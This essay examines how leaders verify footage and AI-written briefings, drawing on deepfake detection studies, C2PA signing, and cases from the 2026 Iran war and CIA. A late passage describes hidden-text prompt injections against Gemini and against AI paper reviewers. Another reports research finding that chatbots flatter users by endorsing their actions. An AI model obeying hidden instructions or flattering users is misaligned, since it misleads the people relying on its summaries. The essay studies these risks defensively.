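Habgood-Coote's reply therefore helps a leader only if some of the people who enforce the rules are outside the reporting line. An audit office could keep the original files, use its own cameras and have the power to discipline staff who fake recordings. But if the department also appoints the auditors, the minister still has no independent channel.

Courts have long dealt with this problem, because the people who supply evidence often want to win. *Deepest Fakes* (Diamantis, Sullivan and Alshanetsky, 2026), published in the *George Washington Law Review* in February, considers how courts might cope in the worst case, in which fakes cost nothing and no examination of the video itself can expose them. It argues that detection software is unlikely to prevent this, because whoever builds a generator can use each new detector to train it. For example, researchers once found that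 faked faces blinked at the wrong rate, but generators soon produced faces that blinked normally.

They argue that this gives people a better reason for doubt than Descartes had when he imagined a demon deceiving his senses, because there is plenty of evidence that deepfakes exist and none that the demon does. They still expect courts to manage. Their solution is to use testimony to support recordings, which reverses Rini's picture.

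Diamantis and colleagues give the example of a car crash that a bystander caught on her phone while filming her dog. She testifies that she did not see the crash, that the phone was on its default settings and that the video looks the same as when she filmed it. The original is still on the phone. Software could have generated the whole scene, but she has no reason to fake a video and lie under oath about strangers. The paper also cites American courts that have refused to reject recordings merely because somebody could have faked them.

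A leader can ask similar questions about who filmed a clip, why they were there and what they stood to gain. After the fire at Mr. M.'s plant, a clip from a delivery driver who happened to be filming his own lorry would have been stronger evidence than one from the plant manager. But a trial also has an opposing side with time to look for weaknesses in the evidence, while a commander may have ten minutes and a staff who all agree. To get the same protection, a leader would need someone whose job is to challenge the footage and whose career does not depend on the department that supplied it.

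### Signatures, edit histories and watermarks

Engineers have tried to help by making genuine recordings easier to recognise. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and other organisations founded in 2021. Provenance is the documented history of a file, from the device that made it through each later edit. Under the standard, that history builds up as follows:

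1. When someone takes a picture, the camera calculates a hash, a short code that would almost certainly come out differently if anyone changed the file. It puts the hash in a record with details such as the time and the type of device.
2. The camera signs the record with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with a matching public key, but cannot produce it without the secret one. A certificate links the key to the camera's manufacturer.
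3. If an editor crops the picture in software that supports the standard, the software keeps the old record and adds a new one. This lists the change, contains a new hash and carries the software's own signature.
4. The viewer's software recalculates the latest hash, checks the signatures and certificates, and displays the history.

If someone alters the picture without adding a record, the hash no longer matches. But anyone can delete the whole history, for instance by taking a screenshot, and many online services have removed it from files automatically. The viewer then has an ordinary file with no evidence either way.

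Watermarks partly address this. A watermark is a pattern in the picture or sound that people do not notice but software can detect, and it can survive some compression and cropping. Some AI developers add one to everything their systems generate, as Google does with SynthID. If a recording's history has been deleted, a reference number in the watermark can lead to a stored copy.

An AI developer's watermark in a video is good evidence that AI generated or edited it. The lack of a watermark is weak evidence that the video is genuine, because a forger can choose a generator that does not add one or try to remove one that was added. A forger who can imitate the watermark could also discredit a genuine recording by adding it.

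A valid signature shows that a device or program with a particular key signed a particular file and that nobody has changed the file since, but not that the event in the picture was real. A signed video of a repair crew may show actors. Diamantis and colleagues point out that a forger can play a deepfake on a screen and film the screen with a genuine camera. Some Sony cameras record depth to help expose this trick, since a screen is flat. The signature does not confirm the location either, because people have been able to falsify satellite positioning data for decades.

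The recording device itself may be unreliable. In 2018, researchers showed they could alter footage on police body cameras. In 2025, a photographer found a way to make a Nikon camera digitally sign a picture it had not taken, and Nikon revoked the certificates it had issued. A phone may also sign a photograph after its software has sharpened it by adding estimated detail, and the signature does not correct any errors in that detail.

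How much a signed recording proves to a minister depends largely on who controls the cameras and signing keys. A department that owns signing cameras can sign a staged scene as easily as a real one. Tech Policy Press' *In Post-Authenticity AI Age, Knowledge Institutions Matter More Than Ever* argues more broadly that provenance systems are only as credible as the institutions that validate them. Signatures are more useful in disputes about whether a recording was altered. If an inspector's camera signs a video on site, officials further up the chain cannot edit it without invalidating the signature, although they can still withhold it.

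Adoption was still partial in 2026. Leica released the first camera with built-in C2PA signing in 2023, and Google's Pixel 10 phones have signed photographs by default since 2025. Diamantis and colleagues wrote in early 2026 that "some" recording devices can authenticate what they capture. Older cameras remain in use, so a leader will receive many genuine recordings without signatures. California passed a law in 2025 that requires large online platforms to show provenance data from 2027 and makers of new cameras and phones to offer it from 2028.

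As signing spreads, a missing signature will become stronger evidence that a video is false. In the commander's example, false videos turn up in 30% of the cases where nothing happened. If forgers get a valid signature in only 0.1% of those cases, and one genuine video in ten is signed, a signed video gives the commander about 91% confidence that the shelling happened. An unsigned one gives 23%, only slightly less than the 25% that any video gave before signing existed. If nine genuine videos in ten are signed, an unsigned one gives only 3%. A soldier who filmed the shelling but deleted the file's history to hide whose phone it came from would then find it very hard to persuade the commander.

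## Selected, fabricated and wrongly dismissed footage

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran at the end of February 2026. Over the next month, according to NBC News, officials showed President Donald Trump videos picked to highlight American successes. That month he also saw false footage of an American aircraft carrier on fire, and he dismissed a type of explosive boat as an AI invention, although boats of that type had hit ships.

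### Two minutes of successful strikes

In late March, NBC News reported, citing three current US officials and one former official, that the military had compiled a video update for Trump every day since the war began. Each video showed the biggest and most successful strikes on Iranian targets from the previous 48 hours, according to the report's opening, as quoted in Mediaite's *Trump Gets Daily Video War Briefings of ‘Stuff Blowing Up’*. The videos usually ran about two minutes.

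The clips were selected, and a rough calculation shows how selective the video could be. In the Trump administration's *Remarks During a Board of Trustees Meeting* (2026), Trump said on 16 March that US forces had struck more than 7,000 targets. That is about 400 a day, or 800 every 48 hours. A two-minute video of five-second clips could show 24 of those 800 strikes. Even if only one strike in five had succeeded, officials would have had 160 successes to choose from, and the video could have looked the same as if every strike had succeeded. Such a video could show Trump that his forces had destroyed particular targets, but not how the campaign was going.

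Mint's *Trump’s war briefings feature daily video clips of US military strikes*, a fuller account of the NBC report, says some of Trump's allies feared that he was not getting the whole picture. Officials said that the information he received emphasised American achievements and gave comparatively little detail about what Iran had done. One said that they couldn't tell him everything that happened, and that briefings about American victories got better feedback from aides, which is a mild form of the incentive Downs described. Officials also said the videos added to Trump's frustration with the press, because he wondered why journalists did not report the successes he was seeing. Antena 3's *Cum este informat Trump despre războiul din Iran* reports that the allies worried he might not be receiving the full picture or might not be absorbing it, and a better video would solve only the first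 problem.

Trump reportedly first learned from the media that an Iranian strike had damaged five US refuelling planes in Saudi Arabia, according to Particle.news' *Trump Is Shown Daily Two-Minute Iran War Highlights That Emphasize U.S. Strikes*. A video of strikes on Iran would not have shown him this damage. The *Wall Street Journal* had reported that the planes were damaged but not fully destroyed, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump denies reports of US aircraft losses at Saudi's Prince Sultan base*. Trump replied that four had virtually no damage and that none were destroyed, although the newspaper had not said they were.

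The officials NBC cited said that besides watching the video, Trump spoke to senior military and intelligence advisers and to foreign leaders, followed the news, and often took calls from outside advisers. The White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, called the claim that he was not fully informed "absolutely false". She said he sought the opinion of everyone in the room and expected complete honesty from his top advisers. Sean Parnell, the chief Pentagon spokesman, said Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was in constant communication with Trump about every aspect of the operation.

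These replies address how widely Trump consulted, but not what the video left out. Advisers who answer every question honestly may still never mention the damaged planes if nobody asks about them. But NBC's sources were anonymous and may not have known everything Trump heard elsewhere. Foreign leaders and outside callers are also more independent of the US military than another military briefing would be.

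Officials could make such a video more informative by drawing 24 strikes at random from the full list, including the ones that missed. If one strike in five had succeeded, about five of the 24 clips would show a success. To cover Iranian strikes on American and allied forces, officials would need a second sample.

### A burning aircraft carrier and a phone call

At the same event on 16 March, Trump complained that Iran had shown the aircraft carrier USS Abraham Lincoln on fire. He said he had called "the General" and told him that the ship looked as if it was burning down. According to Trump, the general replied that it wasn't, and that nobody had fired a bullet at it. The general was probably Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whom the transcript's notes list among the people Trump referred to. Trump did not say which footage he had seen or when he made the call.

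Tuquero (2026), in *Videos do not show missile strike on USS Abraham Lincoln*, examined two of the false clips in circulation for the fact-checker PolitiFact. In the first, the planes had unrealistic shapes, and the deck had empty space on only one side of the painted runway lines, while photographs of the real carrier show space on both sides. The second clip had been online since June 2025 and may have come from a video game. Trump blamed AI for the false footage, but the second clip may have required only an old file and a new caption, and AI-detection software might have found nothing wrong with it.

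The phone call worked because Trump asked about the ship instead of the video. The general could answer without knowing anything about deepfakes, because he needed only a report from the carrier, where a fire would have been hard to miss. The security scholar Robert Farley told Tuquero that people on the carrier and nearby vessels would have witnessed an attack. Whoever made the footage also had no influence over what the general said, because Trump had chosen whom to call. Callback procedures for catching impersonators rely on the same principle.

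Even so, Trump probably got one detail wrong. On 15 March he wrote on his social network, Truth Social, that the carrier "was not even shot at". But on 1 March US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, had said that the missiles launched "didn't even come close" to the ship, which suggests that Iran had fired at it. The general may have told Trump otherwise, or Trump may have simplified what he heard. Whether Iran had fired at the ship would matter to anyone deciding where to station it.

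The general could check Iranian footage independently, but not the US military's own conduct. If Trump had wanted to know whether the navy had protected the carrier properly, he would have had good reason to ask someone else as well.

### The boats that Trump dismissed

Trump's post of 15 March also said that Iran had shown phony "Kamikaze Boats" that did not exist. His reasons, which he gave reporters on Air Force One that day, were that the boats looked fake, that the United States would have hit them if they were real, and that nobody had seen them (Senate Democrats, *President Trump Speaks to Reporters On Board Air Force One*, 2026).

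By then, there was considerable evidence that they were real. Britain's maritime agency had reported that an unmanned vessel hit the tanker MKD Vyom off Oman on 1 March and killed a crew member. In a Reuters report, Bryan-Low (2026) described footage of a second attack, on the tanker Sonangol Namibe near the Iraqi port of Khor al Zubair. A small object shaped like a speedboat races towards the ship and explodes against its side. Two maritime specialists thought it was a naval drone. At the time, Reuters could not determine who was responsible for either attack.

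On the night of 11 March, two more tankers, the Safesea Vishnu and the Zefyros, caught fire in Iraqi waters. *US-owned tanker attacked near Iraq was hit by unmanned boats* (Baertlein, 2026) reports that the owner of the Safesea Vishnu spoke to the surviving crew and concluded that two unmanned boats full of explosives had rammed the ship. One of its 28 crew members died. The manager of the Zefyros said a projectile had hit that ship. *Video shows moment ship struck off Iraq* (Euronews, 2026) reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed to have attacked a vessel and released a video of explosions.

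In the Reuters article *Trump accuses Iran of using AI to spread disinformation*, Cai (2026) counters Trump's remarks with footage that the agency had verified. Cai describes the images as showing explosive-laden Iranian boats appearing to attack the two tankers. Other descriptions are more cautious. Daily Sabah's *1 dead, 2 oil tankers set ablaze off Iraq* says the verified images showed the ships engulfed in fireballs, and attributes the claim that boats caused them to Iraqi authorities. Reuters' notes on a clip from Iranian state television, *J062-IRAK EXPLOSION PETROLERO* (2026), list an explosion and a burning tanker but no boat.

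According to the notes, Reuters staff identified the ship in that clip from older images, compared the clip with a separate video of the two damaged tankers, and consulted ship-tracking data. They found no copies online from before 12 March, but they could not independently confirm the exact date of the recording. These checks are good evidence that the tankers burned. The evidence that boats caused the fires came mainly from the crew, Iraqi officials, the British agency and the footage of the Sonangol Namibe. Since these sources did not all depend on Iran or on one another, Trump had little reason to reject them all. By late March, Israel National News was reporting as fact that Iran had used sea drones against tankers at least twice.

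Trump could have tested his belief with another phone call, asking a naval officer what had hit the tankers. The officer would not have needed to judge whether the boats in a video looked real. Baertlein reports that the navy had already been refusing almost daily requests to escort ships because it thought the risk of attack was too high.

Trump also said that a rally of 250,000 people for Iran's new supreme leader was "totally AI generated" and never took place. He said he had been surprised by the pictures, because he believed that Iranians hated their leaders, and had since found out that the pictures were fake. He did not say who told him or how that person knew. Cai found no Western report that gave the 250,000 figure, so Trump may have been right to doubt the size of the crowd, but several pro-government demonstrations had taken place and many news organisations had published photographs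 of crowds. *Social media feeds are awash with Iran war misinformation* (Tuquero, 2026) reports that a social media account called one of these photographs AI-generated, although a photojournalist had taken it and the *New York Times* had published it.

### Checking the file and checking the event

An authenticity check looks for signs that someone generated, altered or reused a file. For each case, the table lists what this check could find alongside a question about the event itself.

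| Footage | Result of checking the file | Question about the event |
|---|---|---|
| Daily video of strikes | Nothing wrong | How many strikes failed, and what did Iran hit? |
| Carrier on fire | Wrong deck details, or an older copy online | Is the ship on fire? |
| Attack on the tankers | No sign of fakery | What does the crew say hit the ship? |

Only the carrier footage fails the check. The strike video passes because its clips can all be genuine. The tanker footage should pass too, but a viewer who already thinks it is fake can credit that to a skilled forger. A C2PA signature would have done little to persuade Trump, because the video came from Iran, which he did not trust to sign it honestly.

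He had some reason to be suspicious. PolitiFact describes a history of Iranian disinformation campaigns that included fabricated information. But, as Fallis's argument implies, that history lowers the credibility of all Iran's videos without helping anyone identify the false ones.

### The liar's dividend

In their work on deepfakes, the law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for what liars gain by dismissing genuine evidence as fake. Trump may have believed that the boats were fake, in which case he was not lying. He could still have gained politically from the denial while misjudging a real threat to shipping.

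In *The Liar's Dividend* (2025), Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested whether the tactic works, using five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned about real scandals involving politicians. Some then saw a hypothetical response in which the politician falsely called the story misinformation, either by stressing how hard it is to know what is true or by urging supporters to rally against the other side. For comparison, others saw a hypothetical apology or no response.

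When participants had read about the scandal, both kinds of false claim raised support for the politician among members of different parties. They also worked better than apologising or staying silent. The claims were largely ineffective when participants had watched a video of the scandal. They did not reduce participants' general trust in the media.

The video result suggests that the backstop Rini described still worked for these participants, who mostly believed a recording over a politician's denial. But Schiff and colleagues ran the experiments before convincing text-to-video tools were widely available, and the same denials might work better now. They also studied voters judging politicians, and a minister who hears "that clip is AI" from a trusted deputy may be easier to persuade, or may know the deputy well enough to be harder to fool.

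### How well people and software detect fakes

A denial is easier to believe when people can't tell real footage from fake by looking. *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Alexander Diel and colleagues, 2024) combined the results of 56 papers with 86,155 participants. On average, people classified 55.5% of items correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They scored 62% on audio, 57% on video and 53% on images, and the margin of error for each included 50%. Training and other help, including from AI, raised the average to about 65%.

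Many of those papers tested fakes from older generators, but newer studies have not found people much better at the task. In *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* (2025), Thomas Roca and colleagues at Microsoft analysed about 287,000 judgements by more than 12,500 players of an online quiz, who were right 62% of the time. The players did best on portraits and had more trouble with natural and urban landscapes, yet leaders often need to judge pictures of damaged streets and bridges.

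Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Hany Farid (2025) found in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* that listeners identified an AI voice as AI only about 60% of the time. When the listeners heard a real person and an AI copy of that person, they thought the two were the same speaker about 80% of the time.

Katie Gray and colleagues (2025) tested how well 664 people could spot AI-generated faces. Some were "super-recognisers", who are exceptionally good at remembering faces. Without training, the super-recognisers spotted 41% of the AI-generated faces and the other participants spotted 31%, so both groups would have done better by guessing. About five minutes of training on common flaws in these faces raised the figures to 64% and 51%.

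Professional experience may help less when nobody has warned the viewer to expect fakes, which is usually the case for a leader watching a briefing. In a 2026 study in *Radiology*, Mickael Tordjman and colleagues showed 17 radiologists X-rays, some of them made with ChatGPT. Only 41% of the radiologists noticed anything artificial before they knew the purpose of the study. Once they knew, they classified 75% of the images correctly.

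No published study appears to have tested ministers, heads of government or senior commanders in this way. They may be more suspicious than the public, and they have staff to help them. But they also watch footage quickly, between other tasks, and studies of other professionals don't suggest that seniority would make them good at judging it. Trump's experience with the carrier and the boats shows that a leader can make both kinds of mistake within weeks, but not how often leaders do.

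In laboratory tests, software can detect fakes much better than people can. Roca and colleagues reported that a Microsoft detector was right more than 95% of the time on both real and AI-generated images. Detectors have more difficulty with material from the internet, because people have compressed, cropped and re-recorded files, and the fakes may come from generators that the detector's developers never used.

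Nuria Chandra and colleagues measured this drop in *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025). They collected 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that circulated online in 2024, from 88 websites and in 52 languages. They scored detectors by AUC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine item. Compared with earlier tests, the AUC of leading open-source detectors fell by 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, so an almost perfect detector whose AUC fell by half would become nearly useless. Commercial detectors did better but were still less accurate than human forensic analysts.

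General-purpose chatbots are not a safe way to check whether footage is real. *Video Reality Test* (2025) used short close-up videos made for their soothing sounds. The best AI model it tested, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, was right 56% of the time against the most convincing video generator, compared with 81% for human experts. Both generators and chatbots have improved since, so these exact figures are already out of date. The open-source intelligence analyst Tal Hagin told Tuquero in March 2026 that even seasoned experts were finding fabrications harder to identify.

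When most of the footage that reaches leaders is genuine, even a fairly accurate detector can lead them to dismiss real clips. Suppose a commander receives 100 clips, of which 20 are fake. An aide who correctly judges 62% of both genuine and fake clips would catch about 12 fakes but also flag about 30 of the 80 genuine clips. A detector that is right 90% of the time about both would catch 18 fakes and flag 8 genuine clips. Nearly a third of the clips it flagged would be genuine, and one of those might show an explosive boat.

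## Briefings and summaries written by AI

Leaders rely on text even more than on footage, and somebody has to shorten it first. A private secretary who cuts 40 pages to one can usually say afterwards what was left out. An AI system can do the same in seconds for thousands of documents that no official has read, so there may be nobody who can tell the leader what was omitted.

### From 4,000 reports to one page

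Suppose a health minister asks an AI system how a vaccination campaign is going in the north of the country. Clinics there have filed 4,000 reports, and in twelve of them nurses mention that the vaccine arrived warm, which can ruin it.

The system first has to find reports relevant to the question, a step called retrieval. Software commonly converts each text into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, and then fetches the texts closest to the question, say the top 200. If a nurse wrote only "ice packs melted again", the report may not be close enough to a question about a campaign, so perhaps seven of the twelve reports get through. The system also can't fetch a handwritten report that nobody scanned, or one in a database it has no permission to open, and it may not warn that these are missing.

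A second program then ranks the 200 reports by relevance and keeps perhaps 30. Some systems also drop near-duplicates. If five nurses in five towns describe the same fault in similar words, the software may keep only one report. The minister then doesn't learn that five people noticed the fault separately, which was the best evidence that it was widespread.

The system then summarises the reports that remain. Two reports of warm vaccine might become "some sites reported minor transport problems". That is roughly true, but a minister reading it would not guess that the vaccine may be useless.

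Intelligence assessments and many policy papers open with key judgments, the few conclusions a busy reader will see even if they read nothing else. An AI draft might include the judgment, "with moderate confidence," that a campaign is on track. Analysts use that phrase to tell readers how good their sources are and how well those sources agree. A language model may produce it simply because assessments usually contain it. The draft may also give one explanation without mentioning others.

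Finally, an official reads the page and signs it off. Suppose it makes 30 statements, three of them wrong, and the official has time to compare five with the original reports. If the official picks the five at random, there is a 57% chance of missing all three errors. Checking more statements would improve those odds, but even an official who checked all 30 would find only the two reports of warm vaccine behind "minor transport problems", not the ten that the system had already dropped.

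A log of what the system fetched and discarded would let someone trace where the nurses' reports were left out. Without a log, asking the question again may not help, because the system can fetch different reports or word its answer differently the second time.

### The CIA's AI-generated report

In a speech on 9 April 2026, the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). Accounts differ on how much people contributed. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) describes a report with no human involvement, and The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, citing Politico, calls it fully autonomous. Defense One's wording does not rule out that an analyst chose the question,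 supplied the sources or edited the draft.

Ellis also said the CIA would put AI "co-workers" into all its analytic platforms; Semafor reports the timeline as within two years. They will draft key judgments, edit for clarity, compare drafts with the agency's standards and flag trends. He expects officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade. The Decoder reports that humans will continue to make the important decisions, and Government Executive's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) also reports that they will stay in the process. This commitment does not specify what they will check.

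Ellis said the AI "won't do the thinking for our analysts", but much of that thinking goes into deciding what the key judgments are. An analyst starting from a blank page has to work out what the question is and which explanations are plausible. Given a fluent draft, the analyst mostly decides whether to change it, and may change very little when tired and on a deadline.

Even experienced reviewers may miss errors in the AI-written briefings they approve. In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed experiments on people who supervised automated systems such as aircraft displays. Both experts and novices missed problems that the automation failed to flag and followed its advice when it was wrong, and neither training nor instructions reliably prevented this. A written assessment may be harder to supervise than a cockpit display,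 because a judgment about a foreign government may take years to prove right or wrong, far longer than an instrument reading.

AI drafting could also reduce disagreement among analysts. If every analyst uses a model that favours the most common interpretation, the agency may produce ten assessments that agree because they share a source, and a leader could mistake this for confirmation. Using several models would help, but if their developers trained them on much the same text, it would help less than it seems to. Agencies can also label the passages that AI wrote, keep the prompts, and assign someone to argue the opposite case.

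The effect on junior staff would take longer to appear. Analysts learn judgment partly by having senior colleagues criticize their drafts. If AI writes the drafts, fewer people may eventually be able to tell when one is wrong.

### A Chinese ship's cargo

In spring 2026, a false report that an analyst had prepared with AI nearly led US forces to board a Chinese ship. The report circulated across the US military during the war with Iran and claimed that the ship was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

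The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* relays an account of an analyst at Special Operations Command who gave a chatbot classified signals intelligence and public information, including details from a ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot wrongly identified the cargo as nuclear components. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into an intelligence report. Military aircraft were already in the air when officials looked at the intelligence more closely, discovered the chatbot's role and stopped the operation.

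The second use of AI may have done as much damage as the first. The report was "formatted like any other", according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. Readers take a standard format as a sign that someone has evaluated the sources. If the commanders had received a chatbot's answer pasted into an email, they would probably have asked where it came from.

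CNN relied on four anonymous sources, and the Pentagon did not respond to its questions. Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report 'Almost Started A War'* adds that CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying. Officials told CNN that the government had no single set of standards for verifying AI output, and several sources said younger analysts were more likely to trust the tools without enough scrutiny. One source said similar errors had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence community. The ship incident shows how far such an error can spread, but nobody has published a count that would show how common these errors are.

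### How often AI summaries are wrong

In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (2025), Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee measured a less dramatic error, in which a summary's conclusion is broader than the original's. In a typical case, a finding that a drug "reduced pain in these patients" becomes a statement that it "reduces pain". They had ten language models summarise abstracts and articles from leading science and medical journals, and compared 4,900 summaries with the originals.

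Three of the models, DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases. The odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in AI summaries as in human-written ones. Asking the models to avoid inaccuracies made them overgeneralise more, and newer models tended to do worse than older ones.

A commander could easily miss the same change in a field report. "Patrols met no resistance in three villages on Monday" describes what soldiers saw. By changing the tense and dropping the number, a summary can turn this into "Patrols meet no resistance in the district," which is a forecast about villages the soldiers have not visited.

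*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, reports a test in which journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity about current events. The journalists marked more than 3,000 answers in 14 languages and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. Of all the answers, 31% had serious sourcing problems, such as citing an article that did not support the claim, and 20% had major accuracy problems. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers.

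These assistants had to find their own sources on the web. An official who gives an AI system a fixed set of documents removes one cause of error, so the 45% probably overstates the risk in that setting. Both tests also used models that companies have since replaced.

Some errors had already become rarer by then. The BBC found significant problems in 51% of answers in a similar test in late 2024, and in 37% in its part of the larger study in mid-2025. The software company Vectara measures how often models' summaries include claims that the source does not support. On its original set of short documents, GPT-4's rate was about 3% in 2023, and the best models got below 1% by 2025. But when Vectara switched to longer and harder documents in November 2025, several leading models exceeded 10%.

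Even low error rates add up when a briefing draws on many summaries. If it draws on 20 and each has a 1% chance of containing an invented claim, there is an 18% chance that at least one does, assuming the errors are independent. At 10% each, the chance is 88%.

Invention in summaries of short texts is therefore the one error that has clearly become less common. Peters and Chin-Yee found no similar decline in overgeneralisation up to early 2025. Omission is harder to judge because tests like Vectara's count only what a summary adds. A summary of the clinic reports could get a perfect score even if it left out every mention of warm vaccine.

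### Leaders who ask chatbots themselves

Some leaders bypass their staff and ask a chatbot directly. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the newspaper *Dagens Industri* in August 2025 that he quite often used ChatGPT and the French service Le Chat for a second opinion. He asked them what others had done and whether the government should think the complete opposite. Critics objected that Swedes had not voted for ChatGPT. His spokesman said Kristersson gave it no sensitive information and used it only for rough guidance.

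Leaders can sensibly ask a chatbot for the opposite view, because it risks nothing by disagreeing with them, but it may still tend to agree. Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did. Participants also rated the flattering answers as better. Leaders who choose the chatbot they find most useful may therefore choose the one that agrees with them most.

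*What Trump Has Built* (Cortellessa, 2026), a TIME magazine profile, reports that Donald Trump used a chatbot on a military matter. *How Trump Uses AI Chatbots* (Goddard, 2026) reproduces the relevant paragraphs. During a private meeting with Elon Musk in the Oval Office in December 2025, Trump spent hours questioning Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company xAI. He asked how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro. According to an official who was present, Grok's answer was that Maduro was an unpopular and repressive dictator and that many people in Venezuela would celebrate if he fell. American forces seized Maduro the next month, and celebrations followed. Officials said Trump came away thinking Grok was "ingenious".

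Bot Mutiny's *Trump Quizzed Grok on Maduro Capture Reaction, TIME Reports* (2026) notes that TIME included no response about the exchange from the White House, Musk or xAI. In late October two senior House Democrats, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, demanded that Trump preserve his chatbot records. The Daily Beast's *Trump Hit With Demand Over His Secret Chatbot Sessions* reports that a White House official then told Politico that the White House keeps all the records the law requires. This reply does not establish whether Trump consulted Grok about Venezuela.

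It is also unclear whether the answer influenced Trump. The Korea Times' *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (2026) found no evidence that the chatbot determined the operation. But Landymore (2026), in *Trump Living in Alternate World of AI Slop, Insiders Say*, says TIME reported that the conversations encouraged Trump to invade. TIME's paragraphs describe only a question, an answer and his later admiration, so this is a case of a human summary overgeneralising, as AI summaries do.

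If the account is right, Trump had little reason to be so impressed. The prediction that "many" Venezuelans would celebrate would have been hard to prove wrong, since it could be true even if many others were furious. Maduro's unpopularity was also well known. A better test would have been specific forecasts, written down beforehand, on matters where Trump's advisers disagreed.

Grok let Trump bypass the intelligence agencies, but not Musk, who was in the room and whose company controls how Grok answers. The question was also sensitive, because anyone who could read it might have guessed what Trump was considering. Raskin and Garcia asked whether AI vendors can keep or read White House prompts, according to MeriTalk's *House Democrats Demand White House Preserve AI Chatbot Records*.

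Records also let others check the advice. In March 2025, *New Scientist* used freedom of information law to obtain the ChatGPT history of Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary. He had asked why small businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts he should appear on. Anyone could then judge the questions and the answers. The US National Archives advises agencies to keep AI results that officials rely on in making decisions, according to FedScoop's *Trump's AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*.

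A personal agent is an AI program with access to a user's accounts. It can read incoming mail, decide what deserves attention and sometimes reply, without the user asking it a question. The executives Mintzberg watched skimmed nearly a third of their mail, so they at least knew it had come. If an agent answers or files a letter, the leader may never learn that it existed.

Senders can also try to influence the software. In July 2025, 0din, a Mozilla programme that pays people to find flaws in AI, showed that white text on a white background in an email could make Google's Gemini add a false security warning to its summary. The same month, the newspaper *Nikkei* found 17 research papers with hidden instructions for AI reviewers to praise them. A department that knows the minister's AI will read its report first could hide instructions in it too.

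### Finding the report that a hierarchy buried

The main argument for AI briefings is that the old system also lost important warnings. In July 2001, Kenneth Williams, an FBI agent in Phoenix, warned in a memo that followers of Osama bin Laden might be training at American flight schools, and recommended that the bureau compile a list of the schools. The 9/11 Commission found that managers of the two headquarters units he addressed it to did not see the memo until after the attacks of 11 September. In August, FBI agents in Minneapolis separately detained a flight student, Zacarias Moussaoui, whom they suspected of planning a hijacking.

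AI could have read both offices' files on the day they arrived and pointed out the connection. It has no career to protect, and it can read reports from the field directly, before details are lost as they pass through several layers of officials. But the FBI had many other leads in 2001, and most of them turned up nothing. If a system had flagged hundreds of possible connections a week, people would have had to investigate them and might have started ignoring it.

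How a leader words the question greatly affects what the system finds. The health minister's system missed most of the nurses' reports because it looked for reports that resembled a general question. The minister could instead tell it to read all 4,000 reports one at a time, record every physical problem with the vaccine and count the clinics that mention each. At 300 words a report, that is 1.2 million words, which current systems can process quickly and cheaply. If the system recognised the problem in eleven of the twelve reports, the minister would learn of eleven clinics with warm vaccine.

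This works only if the people under scrutiny do not control the system. A health department that writes the system's instructions could tell it to focus on progress towards targets. The department would not have to suppress any reports, and could truthfully say that the AI had access to all of them.

### Asking for the original documents

A leader who distrusts a summary can ask to see its sources. If one of them is a nurse's report about a vaccine, the leader can see first-hand what the nurse wrote, without any changes the AI made to the wording, but still has only the nurse's word about the vaccine. Whether the leader also finds out what the AI left out depends on who picks the documents.

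| Request | Who or what picks the documents | What the leader could discover |
|---|---|---|
| The reports behind this paragraph | The AI | Misquotation or a lost qualification |
| Fifty reports drawn at random from the full list | Chance | A common problem that the summary left out |
| Every report from one named clinic in May | The leader | Anything that clinic reported |
| Every report containing the word "warm" | The leader's choice of word | A rare problem, if the nurses used that word |

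Requests of the first type are the easiest to make, because many AI systems attach links to their sources. They would have been useful with the Chinese ship, where a commander could have asked for the manifest and had someone who knew about cargo read it. For the vaccination campaign, the links would lead only to the 30 reports the system kept, which included just two of the twelve about warm vaccine.

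A random draw can also miss rare warnings. If 400 of the 4,000 reports mentioned warm vaccine, a sample of 50 would almost certainly include at least one of them. If only twelve did, the chance would be about 14%. To find a rare warning, the minister needs either to search for it, which requires suspecting what it might be, or to ask somebody who would know what usually goes wrong. A plain word search would be safer than another AI search, since it returns every match in the text it covers.

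The originals must also come from where the clinics filed them. If the AI supplies a translation or a cleaned-up copy, the minister is still reading its output. And if the AI compiled the "full list", a random draw from it can't turn up a report the AI left out. The minister's office could ask the clinics how many reports they filed, or have each clinic number its reports in order, so that a jump from 112 to 114 would show that one was missing.

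## Photographs and sensor readings as proof of work on the ground

Someone can write a field report without visiting the place it describes, so many government programmes also ask field staff for photographs. The photographs go into a database, and the leader sees only a total on a dashboard, such as 129,046 water works completed.

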